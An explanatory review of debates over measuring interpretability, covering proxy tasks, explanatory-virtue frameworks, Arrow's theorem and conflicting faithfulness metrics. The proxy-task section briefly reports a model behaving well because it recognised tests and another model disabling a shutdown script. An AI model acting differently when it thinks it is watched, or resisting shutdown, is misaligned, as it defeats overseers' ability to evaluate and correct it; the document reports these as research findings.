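Marks is right that Ngo's historical examples do not reveal a specific flaw in the win rate. But the atomic bomb confirmed a theory physicists already had, so it does not show that tests chosen beforehand would have led them to it. A win rate can show that a tool helps with problems in the testbeds, but it does not measure whether the tool can discover a kind of problem that nobody thought to include.

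### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced a similar change of direction. The company's interpretability team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now works on problems it considers important for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, and measures progress with proxy tasks. A proxy task is an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. A task is suitable only if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to that goal.

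The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as directions from sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing. The direction may also have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. The team thinks this is unlikely but important to check.

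The team's work on sparse autoencoders is another argument for proxy tasks. In 2024, the researchers mostly measured how accurately these networks reconstructed activations using only a few features. They improved this score but could not say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would make possible. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on these features would be more reliable on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false, and the team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still considers them useful for discovering things researchers did not know to look for.

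The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and the researchers were able to address this without examining the model's internals. They read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, and it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

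Marks proposes one agreed success rate for the whole field, whereas in Google DeepMind's approach each project chooses its own proxy task. The task can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. Researchers can explore freely at first, ideally for about two weeks, and then look for a task. Google DeepMind warns that optimising a proxy too hard can make it misleading. Because each project chooses its own task, researchers can change a bad test quickly, but results from different projects are harder to compare.

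### Critics of proxy tasks

Ngo similarly objected to this approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their discoveries around the expected benefits. Rohin Shah, whose ideas influenced the team, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, defends the goal of full understanding. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. He also thinks full understanding has useful measures of its own, such as whether a model still performs well after researchers remove everything outside a proposed circuit. A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that settling for less would make the ambitious approach hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

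Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that success on a proxy is informative about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would work on the proxy but fail on the goal. Suppose two lie detectors are both 95% accurate on a test, but one responds to dishonesty and the other to the word "lie". The second would miss any liar who avoided the word. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations they cannot distinguish with their evidence and when they expect a result to hold elsewhere.

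As an example, they cite classifiers based on sparse autoencoders, which failed on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind's post uses much the same finding to argue for proxy tasks, because a task revealed the weakness. The two positions are compatible, because Google DeepMind also advises researchers to test their methods on different data and to ask how a proxy could diverge from the goal. But researchers must then judge which differences matter, and they cannot do that from a success rate alone.

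*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, argues that the approach combines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers have learned something real about a model and one for whether a chosen metric has improved. The post predicts that the second will crowd out the first because improvements in a metric are easier to see. Methods that look inside a model take extra work but have to compete with simpler methods that do not, so the research that survives may be whatever wins, even if it teaches people little about the model.

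David Bau makes a related defence of curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. In response, Orgad and colleagues agree that some research need not have an immediate use, but think the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings make possible.

Google DeepMind's post also answers part of the criticism in advance. It says proxy tasks can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to uncover a goal that someone else has planted in a model. It also distinguishes projects that offer a new method, which should be compared with simpler methods, from projects that offer an insight, which mainly need to make correct and non-obvious predictions. Insight projects therefore don't have to beat a simpler method, but the two kinds of project no longer share a success rate.

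## The view that explanation quality does not reduce to one number

Google DeepMind holds new methods and new insights to different standards. Some researchers go further and argue that no single number can measure how good an explanation is. One group wants several measures, because an explanation can be good in some respects and bad in others. Another thinks interpretability is too new a field for researchers to know what to measure.

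### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

The idea of using several criteria comes from the philosophy of science. In 1977, Thomas Kuhn listed five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) explains that Kuhn saw no unique way to combine them. Two scientists could agree on the list but weight the qualities differently and choose different theories, without either being irrational.

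Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this approach to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal causes of a network's behaviour. One of their reasons was a case in which two groups of researchers had proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, and both looked valid. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework lists properties that, in their view, make an explanation more likely to be true. The list draws on four philosophical accounts:

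- The Bayesian account values accuracy, which is the probability that an explanation assigns to what researchers observed. It also values precise predictions and explanations that were plausible before the evidence came in.
- The Kuhnian account adds consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness. A fruitful explanation correctly predicts observations that its creators did not have when they devised it.
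- The account of the physicist David Deutsch, which builds on Karl Popper's, values explanations that are testable and hard to vary.
- The nomological account values general laws, such as the law that gases expand with heat at constant pressure.

These virtues matter only if the explanation concerns the model itself, refers to things that exist inside it, traces a chain of causes and makes testable predictions.

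Ayonrinde and Jaburi give formulas for most of the virtues. Two of the formulas separate how well an explanation accounts for individual observations from how well it connects them. If E is the explanation and x₁ to xₙ are the observations, then

descriptiveness = log P(x₁|E) + … + log P(xₙ|E)

co-explanation = log P(x₁, …, xₙ|E) − descriptiveness

Suppose a network gets 27 + 38 and 46 + 17 wrong. One explanation is that it makes random errors in half of all sums. Another is that there is a 50% chance it never learned to carry. If it didn't learn, it gets both sums wrong, and if it did, it gets both right. Each error has a probability of 0.5 under either explanation, so with logarithms to base 2 both explanations have a descriptiveness of −2. But the probability of getting both sums wrong is 0.25 under the first explanation and 0.5 under the second. The co-explanation is therefore 0 for the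 first and 1 for the second.

An example adapted from Deutsch illustrates what it means to be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits Hades. The myth is testable, and Australia's opposite seasons refute it, but a storyteller could swap the characters and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a better explanation because each of its details affects what it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would increase

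log P(x|E) − k(E)

where x is all the observations together and k(E) is the explanation's complexity.

If k counts bits the way ARC does, this quantity is ARC's total surprise with the sign reversed. A framework with many virtues therefore contains something very close to the single score that ARC proposed. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask only whether an explanation beats its close neighbours, which is easier than having the highest value of all. In Hilton's circuit of logic gates, pointing out only the final OR gate might pass their test, because the next useful pattern saved barely more bits than it took to describe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count fruitfulness and simplicity, along with being hard to vary, among the most important virtues, and the formula does not include success on future data.

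### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the framework to rate four methods. The simplest, clustering, sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats everything in a group alike. Its explanations are testable, and using fewer groups makes them simpler. However, they do not trace causes and are usually inaccurate for complex models.

Sparse autoencoders do better on accuracy, and researchers test them on new data, but their explanations can be easy to vary. Some features have little effect on the network's output, so researchers can change them with little loss of accuracy. Researchers also often add more features without a clear reason.

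Circuits trace causes, and researchers can test them by changing a component and checking the effect. Their weakness is that each tends to be explained separately. Two related tasks may share components without sharing an explanation, and few general laws predict which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved.

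They are most positive about the proofs of Gross and colleagues, which assess accuracy and simplicity together and generally need a causal explanation to produce a useful guarantee. However, they acknowledge the problem with larger models.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assigned these ratings using their own judgment, on a rubric with three levels for most virtues. The ratings describe which virtues a method takes into account, so a highly rated method could still produce a false explanation. The two rely on philosophical arguments to link the virtues to truth. A test on networks with known mechanisms would be stronger evidence, especially for virtues such as unification, since a network might use unrelated mechanisms for tasks that look similar.

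### When accuracy and simplicity conflict

The most accurate explanation of a network's answer is a complete record of the calculations that produced it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this record is valid, causal and testable, but they consider it a bad explanation because it is as complicated as the network, treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Clustering with only a few groups, by contrast, is simple but often wrong.

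Separate scores can rule out some explanations, but they don't settle this conflict. An explanation can be ruled out if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Gross and colleagues' two sub-cubic proofs take about the same amount of computation, so the one that guarantees lower accuracy can be ruled out. The cubic proof guarantees higher accuracy but takes more computation, so neither it nor the better sub-cubic proof rules out the other. The explanations that remain after all such comparisons form a Pareto frontier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi let researchers choose among them based on their goals.

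Even simplicity can mean several things. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's simplicity by how few features are active at once. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,048,576 features and activates one for each input, while another has 64 and activates three. The first is simpler by this measure. But identifying its active feature takes 20 bits, whereas identifying the second's three takes 18 (6 bits each), so the second gives a shorter description, ignoring how strongly the features are active. *Interpretability as Compression* warns that optimising reconstruction and sparsity alone favours extremely wide autoencoders, and recommends description length instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that description length works better here, but consider it an open question how simplicity should be defined for interpretability.

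### Seven properties and 41 groups of metrics

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) review existing metrics for VXAI, their name for the evaluation of explainable AI. They found 362 publications that introduced metrics requiring no human participants, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and linked each group to one or more of seven desirable properties.

| Property | What it requires |
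|---|---|
| Parsimony | The explanation is concise |
| Plausibility | It matches what people expect |
| Coverage | The method can explain every case |
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning |
| Continuity | Similar cases get similar explanations |
| Consistency | Repeated runs give the same explanation |
| Efficiency | The method is fast and widely applicable |

Fidelity, also called faithfulness, gets the most attention. Eighteen groups of metrics address it directly and three more partially, compared with two groups for consistency and one for efficiency. Despite the many metrics, there is no agreement on how to measure faithfulness, partly because the general requirement leaves designers with choices to make.

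The survey also shows that the field is far from a general-purpose score. Dembinsky and colleagues think 15 of the 41 groups could apply to all five kinds of explanation they consider, but many of these uses are untested. They found published uses of at most 25 groups for any one kind of explanation, and of only two groups for explanations in words.

The survey recommends choosing the properties that matter for the purpose, prioritising faithfulness when in doubt, and then using several complementary metrics. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score, so it suggests comparing each result with the score of a random explanation. The survey organises metrics without testing them, so it cannot show that the metrics in a group agree, or that an explanation that scores well on all seven properties is trustworthy.

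### Why combining the scores is difficult

Some researchers combine several metrics into one score, but Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this. The choice of formula can change which explanation ranks higher. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for parsimony, and a second scores 0.55 for both. The first has the higher ordinary average (0.6 to 0.55), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (0.55 to 0.45), because low scores reduce the harmonic mean more.

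Ranking explanations instead of scoring them avoids arguments about scales but creates a different problem. Suppose three criteria rank explanations A, B and C as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Fruitfulness | C | A | B |

A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A majority vote among the criteria therefore gives no consistent ranking of the three.

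In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on how a society can combine its members' preferences, and Okasha applies the result to theories by treating each criterion as a voter. With three or more theories, no rule that uses only rankings can always produce an overall ranking and also meet three conditions. First, a theory that ranks above another on every criterion must rank above it overall. Second, the overall order of two theories must depend only on how those two are ordered on each criterion. Third, no single criterion's ranking may always override the others.

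Someone could reject the last condition and let accuracy decide, using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that real data contain random errors, so the theory that fits the data most closely may be fitting the errors.

Okasha prefers to give the rule for combining criteria more information. Arrow's result no longer applies if the criteria produce numbers that can be compared with one another. Bayesians, for example, multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives to the evidence. ARC supplies this kind of information for explanations of networks by measuring both parts of surprise in bits. But Okasha doubts that we can do more than rank theories by a quality such as fruitfulness. Where numbers are available, many rules for combining them become acceptable, which brings back Kuhn's problem of choosing one.

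Philosophers have suggested other ways to avoid Arrow's result. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes expressing the judgments in shared verbal categories. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, notes that there is still debate about whether choosing a theory resembles an election. Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out an overall score for explanations, but it does mean that anyone who proposes one needs more than rankings. Kuhn's argument means that they also have to defend how they combine the criteria.

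### The case against measuring too early

Adding more metrics would not address the concern that Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic raise in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that most researchers trained in mature sciences, where everyone knows what the standard measurements mean. Interpretability has no such agreement, and researchers still debate whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. Biologists discovered cells by looking through microscopes, and counting white blood cells became a tool of cancer research only decades later.

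Olah and Jermyn illustrate the danger of summary numbers with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has 11 pairs of values, x and y. In all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.50, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. Graphs of the data look completely different:

- a loose cloud of points around a straight line
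- a smooth curve
- a nearly perfect straight line with one point far above it
- ten points with the same value of x, and one point far to the right that alone creates the correlation

The datasets look alike from the statistics alone, but graphing them makes it obvious that the straight line describes only the first one well.

Olah and Jermyn also criticise some interpretability papers for what they call "Cargo-Cult Science", a phrase from an essay by the physicist Richard Feynman about research that only looks rigorous. In these papers, researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to a property they care about, and then measure it very carefully. Their error bars show how precisely they measured the metric, but the weaker part of the work is the claim that the metric reliably tracks the property. This criticism applies to a set of seven metrics as much as to one.

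A summary number is most useful when there are only a few hypotheses to choose between. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to test general relativity against one specific rival because they know where the two theories' predictions differ. But a physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear reactions, and no measurement comparing the listed hypotheses would have fixed that. Ngo's objection to win rates relies on a similar point. In the earlier translation example, a score could help choose between "doctor" and "male" as descriptions of a neuron, given suitable sentences, but only after someone had thought of both.

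### The tanh case

Olah and Jermyn's own example comes from Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders. Training includes a penalty that encourages an autoencoder to use few features. The usual version, called L1, grows in proportion to each feature's activation, so it also makes the active features weaker than they should be. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February, Jermyn and three colleagues describe replacing it with

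(A/B) tanh(Bx)

where x is a feature's activation and A and B are settings. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off. If A and B are both 1, raising an activation from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.098 to the penalty, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds less than 0.001. An L1 penalty of the same initial steepness would add 0.1 each time. The tanh penalty therefore discourages weak activations but hardly shrinks strong ones.

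The new autoencoders scored better on both of the team's measures, often by a wide margin. For a given number of active features, they preserved more of the original model's performance. But the researchers found the features themselves much harder to interpret. Many more features were active very often, some on over 10% of the data. The team tried a wide range of settings but could not fix the problem, and put the method aside.

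The case is good evidence that two standard scores can improve while something important gets worse. It does not rule out detecting the problem with a number, because how often a feature is active is a number. The researchers knew to check that frequency only after inspecting the features, the order Olah and Jermyn recommend.

Later work was less favourable to a purely qualitative approach. By August 2024, according to a later edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, the team had built numerical tests of how interpretable features were. In one test, Claude was given texts that had activated a feature and had to predict which of two very similar sentences would also activate it. The researchers compared six kinds of autoencoder and found that the newer kinds, including tanh, beat the standard one. The differences among the newer kinds were too small for the tests to distinguish. The earlier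 problem with tanh had also disappeared, probably because of other changes to training, although the team had not confirmed the cause.

The researchers had chosen these tests partly because the results agreed with the training loss, which combines reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues had called this loss a useful proxy while acknowledging that they had no gold standard. Despite the tanh case, the team used the loss to check the tests on standard autoencoders that differed only in size or training length, where past experience gave more reason to trust it than in a comparison of different penalties. The researchers still thought that fully assessing quality would require a diverse set of tests.

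### Structure as evidence

Olah and Jermyn propose a way to tell a discovery from an illusion when numbers are not enough. They look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or a product of the measuring method, and so must come from the thing under study. The cells Robert Hooke saw through a microscope in the 17th century were too regular to be noise and too complex to be flaws in the lens. His observation would have been convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and reported only this one. Olah and Jermyn see similar evidence in the weights between the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier.

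This standard excludes some heat maps that look highly structured, because most of their structure comes from the photograph. For example, Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps stayed almost unchanged after they randomised a network's weights. A researcher has to rule out every other source of a pattern before crediting the network with it.

The signal of structure can show that a phenomenon is real, but it can't be used to choose between two explanations of it, which is what a score is usually for. For example, Olah and Jermyn write that people could argue about what the weights between curve detectors mean, even though something is clearly there.

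Olah and Jermyn also admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Dembinsky and colleagues go further and criticise the habit of judging explanations by a few examples, which researchers can pick to suit their conclusions. If a heat map for a picture of a bird highlights the background, we cannot tell by looking at it whether the model or the map is at fault. Olah and Jermyn could agree, because such a map would not meet their own standard. But most explanations are less striking than Hooke's cells, and Olah and Jermyn offer much less guidance for those.

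### What makes a measuring device trustworthy

In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, Wentworth and Lorell use a thermometer to explain what a good number would add. They identify two strengths of the thermometer, which are that its output is simple and means the same thing to everyone, and that it is reproducible. The reading is useful because it predicts what will happen in many situations. For example, if one object has a higher reading than another, putting them in contact cools the first and warms the second, other things being equal.

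Wentworth and Lorell contrast this with a common proposal for automating interpretability, in which people write explanations for parts of a network and a second network learns to imitate them. The equivalent for temperature is having people stick their fingers in things, report how hot those things feel, and train a network to copy the reports. This would automate the reports without discovering what makes temperature worth measuring. An interpretability thermometer would take part of a network and return a simple output that reliably predicted something across many contexts. Building one would require finding such a regularity first. Wentworth and Lorell agree with Olah and Jermyn that discovery comes before measurement, but they are more optimistic about how useful a single number could be afterwards.

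One commenter replied that human reports can be the best way to measure something subjective. For example, asking people is a good way to measure how warm a room feels, as opposed to its temperature, which a thermometer measures. Another answered that it is often unclear what human reports measure, so nobody can predict when they will fail. Both points fit the distinction between plausibility, which people's ratings measure directly, and faithfulness, which they do not.

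### What each group would accept as a good number

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept a number for one virtue if it had a single agreed definition and was reported next to the numbers for other virtues. Dembinsky and colleagues would also want to know which scores count as good. Anyone proposing an overall score would also have to justify its weights, and that justification might hold for only one purpose. A hospital could decide that faithfulness matters twice as much as brevity, while a company explaining thousands of decisions to customers might choose the reverse.

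Olah and Jermyn would trust a number based on something researchers had already seen, as long as the researchers kept checking it against direct inspection. A count of very frequent features fits this description. Their essay gives no rule for deciding when researchers have looked enough to start measuring, so two people who accept its argument could still disagree about a particular metric.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard is more definite, because anyone can check whether a number predicts other results in new settings. A TCAV score is as easy to read as a thermometer, but it can change between runs, and scores from different layers can contradict each other. Temperature is also a limited precedent for a general-purpose score. It predicts which way heat will flow between two objects, but an engineer choosing a material for a bridge also needs to know its strength, weight and cost.

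## Whether different faithfulness scores agree

Most faithfulness scores for attributions work by removing parts of the input and recording how the model's output changes. These scores often rank the same explanations in different orders. If faithfulness were as well defined as temperature, different scores would at least produce the same ranking, just as two working thermometers in the same room give the same reading.

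### Three scores and a small model

Comprehensiveness, the score in the earlier flu example, is s(x) − s(x without R), the fall in the model's output when someone deletes the marked words R from the text x. Sufficiency is the fall when someone keeps only those words:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better, but lower sufficiency is better, because words that are enough for the prediction should keep the output high.

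A third score, infidelity, grades a full list of importance values:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, I is a change to the input and φ is the list of importance values. The product φ · I is the drop in output that the values predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. If the change removes words, the predicted drop is the sum of those words' importance values. An infidelity of 0 means every prediction was right.

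A hypothetical model reads a text containing the words A, B and C. Its output is 0.7 if A or B is present, plus 0.3 if C is present, so the full text gets an output of 1. One explanation names A as the important word, and another names C.

| Word named | Output with only that word | Sufficiency | Output without that word | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

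A is a better explanation than C according to sufficiency, but a worse one according to comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct. A alone can produce most of the output, but deleting it changes nothing because B has the same effect.

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many words are removed at a time, so it does not settle which is more faithful. Suppose one explanation gives A, B and C the values 0, 0 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. When a researcher removes one word at a time, the first explanation predicts every drop correctly and has an infidelity of 0, compared with 0.08 for the second. When the researcher removes two words at a time, the first explanation fails to predict the drop of 0.7 from removing A and B together. Its infidelity rises to 0.16, and the second explanation scores better, at 0.08.

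Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three scores can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and three explanations, each ranked best by a different score. The model behaves quite normally, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

### Is the requirement incomplete?

To find out where such scores differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each one in the same form:

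faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)]

Each ω compares the original input with an altered one. The assessment ℓ measures how much the model's response supports the explanation, and the aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number. The researchers rewrote eight existing scores in this form and checked that each kept its original ranking of explanations.

| Score | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour |
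|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes | The importance values predict the change in output |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Sets with more total importance cause larger drops |
| Comprehensiveness | Marked words deleted | The output falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Features replaced, most important first | The output falls quickly |
| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to the top features | The output changes in either direction |
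| Sufficiency | Only the marked words kept | The output stays high |
| Insertion | Pixels restored to a blurred image, most important first | The output rises quickly |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to all but the top features | The output stays the same |

Seven of the eight take an average over the comparisons, and faithfulness correlation computes a correlation.

The scores might differ for three reasons. People might disagree about what faithfulness means, as they do about fairness. They might agree on a general meaning that leaves important details open. Or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second. In their view, all eight scores check whether an explanation's claim about the model is accurate, but that claim is rarely explicit. A list of marked words could mean that the prediction depends on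 those words or that those words are enough to produce it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that measurement error cannot be the cause because the scores define different quantities and would differ even if computed perfectly.

The model with three words supports this argument, since its scores are exact and still conflict. But the argument has two weaknesses. The common form admits only scores that compare a model's outputs for different inputs, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and this would be a disagreement about what faithfulness means. The argument also doesn't rule out measurement error, because two scores can define different quantities and both measure them badly. The paper allows that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed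 feature, could count as part of either the definition or the measurement.

### Credit-denial notices

If the general requirement is incomplete, the purpose of an explanation might supply what is missing. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. A notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal. The official guidance requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it does not require any particular method for choosing them.

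The paper examines a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It switches factors, such as credit history, from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default. These averages are Shapley values, which SHAP also uses. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. For notices of a fixed length, the method gives the same ranking as a version of faithfulness correlation, so a lender who adopts it has in effect chosen a faithfulness score.

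A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, and it should help the applicant qualify in future. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference who only just qualifies. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, although its designers illustrated it with a much stronger applicant. One of two example methods in the official guidance compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the law permits more than one choice of reference.

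The purpose helps less when factors interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
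| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries, because the Shapley calculation splits the joint effect of the other two factors equally between them. But correcting either of those factors would help the applicant more. If the record of heavy credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

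Ranking factors by the right-hand column would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Words A and B in the earlier model have the same relationship.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference close to the approval threshold but does not determine how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment and the aggregation for future work. This is a problem for the view that each task needs one agreed success rate, because even a task with a legal definition and a clear purpose leaves several other choices that people would have to agree on.

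### Tests on image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested several scores on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made heat maps for 10,000 test images with four methods and, for comparison, with an edge detector, which ignores the classifier.

One score measured how far the output fell when up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels were replaced, starting with those the heat map ranked most important. For another, the least important pixels were replaced first, so the output should stay high if the heat map is good. The two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders. SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, did best on the first score, while the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best on the second.

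A map that ignores the classifier cannot explain it faithfully, so the edge detector's success is a serious problem for the second score. Edge maps probably score well because they give low importance to large areas of plain colour. Replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information, whatever the classifier has learned.

The replacement colour also affected the results. When the researchers replaced the most important pixels first, gradient × input came top with the average colour and SHAP came top with random colours. They compared results for individual images using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. When only the colour differed, the correlations for the four heat-map methods were between 0.58 and 0.77. The correlations between this score and one that replaces a single pixel at a time were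 lower, from 0 to 0.34.

An incomplete requirement could explain why the two removal orders disagree, since one tests whether the output depends on the top pixels and the other tests whether it needs the bottom ones. It explains the effect of the replacement colour less convincingly. The reference applicant in a credit notice is meaningful to the person who receives it, but a heat map doesn't specify whether missing pixels should be grey or random, so this part of the disagreement looks more like measurement error.

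Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value in this study was 0.48. Some of the variation could be genuine, because a method may be more faithful on some images than others. Even so, a method's average score is a poor guide to whether to trust its heat map for a particular image. The study used only one classifier, and Tomsett and colleagues present it as an illustration of what can go wrong.

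### Disagreement between explanation methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied disagreement between explanations, which is different from disagreement between scores. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where two explanations disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against refusing the loan.

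The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, they took the 11 words each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same position in both lists. For images, the results depended on the size of the features. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both rated whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that rated single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

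Such conflicts do not prove any of the methods wrong, because the methods may be measuring different things. A good faithfulness score could help people choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists, who in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

### Larger benchmarks

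*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents a much larger benchmark, LATEC, which compares 17 methods using 20 scores, 11 of which measure faithfulness, on photographs and two kinds of three-dimensional data. The table gives the ranks of three methods for photographs, where 1 is the best of 17. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. LRP attention uses the weights a transformer applies when it combines information from different parts of the picture.

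| Faithfulness score | How it alters the picture | Occlusion | LIME | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Blacks out random sets of pixels | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Pixel flipping | Blacks out the most important pixels | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Region perturbation | Puts random values in the most important regions | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| IROF | Puts the average colour in the most important segments | 5 | 12 | 16 |
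| ROAD | Fills in the most important pixels from their neighbours | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Infidelity | Makes random changes | 14 | 16 | 6 |

LIME is not among the better methods here on any of these scores, but LRP attention ranks first on three, sixth on infidelity, and 16th on two. A researcher who used only one or two scores could conclude that LRP attention is the best method or almost the worst. The names of scores can also mislead. LATEC's "sufficiency" measures whether pictures with similar heat maps get the same prediction, which has little to do with whether marked words are sufficient.

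Klein and colleagues tested whether the scores agreed on a method's rank more closely than random rankings would. On photographs, the scores usually did for some methods, including two versions of SHAP. For four other methods, including occlusion, the scores agreed more closely than random rankings in only about 27% of cases, a figure that covers scores for robustness and complexity as well as faithfulness. For occlusion, the faithfulness scores alone never agreed significantly more than random rankings.

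One cause is that some scores resemble the methods they evaluate. Region perturbation replaces parts of the picture and measures the effect. Occlusion produces its explanations in almost the same way, so it ranks third on this score. It ranks much lower on scores that remove individual pixels, because it can only rate whole regions. Scores with similar procedures also tend to agree with one another, so agreement between two scores is weak evidence that either is right.

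LATEC's rankings changed little between datasets or types of network, as long as the kind of data stayed the same. But *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) reports rankings that differed greatly across models, datasets and testing procedures, and were consistent only across versions of the same model saved at different points in its training. LATEC averaged ranks over several scores, which may have hidden some of the variation.

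Newer results show more agreement among some scores. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as receipts and forms, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. Five faithfulness scores had strong rank correlations with one another, and the pattern was similar for each type of task. Infidelity and a score called monotonicity did not correlate with the rest or reliably distinguish the methods, so the researchers consider them unreliable.

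The five scores may agree partly because the researchers standardised the measurement. They grouped features into the same words and image patches for every method, and looked for replacement values that would not make the documents too unnatural. This suggests that some of the disagreement in earlier studies was avoidable. But occlusion ranked as the most faithful method overall, and scores that replace features may favour it for the reason Klein and colleagues identified.

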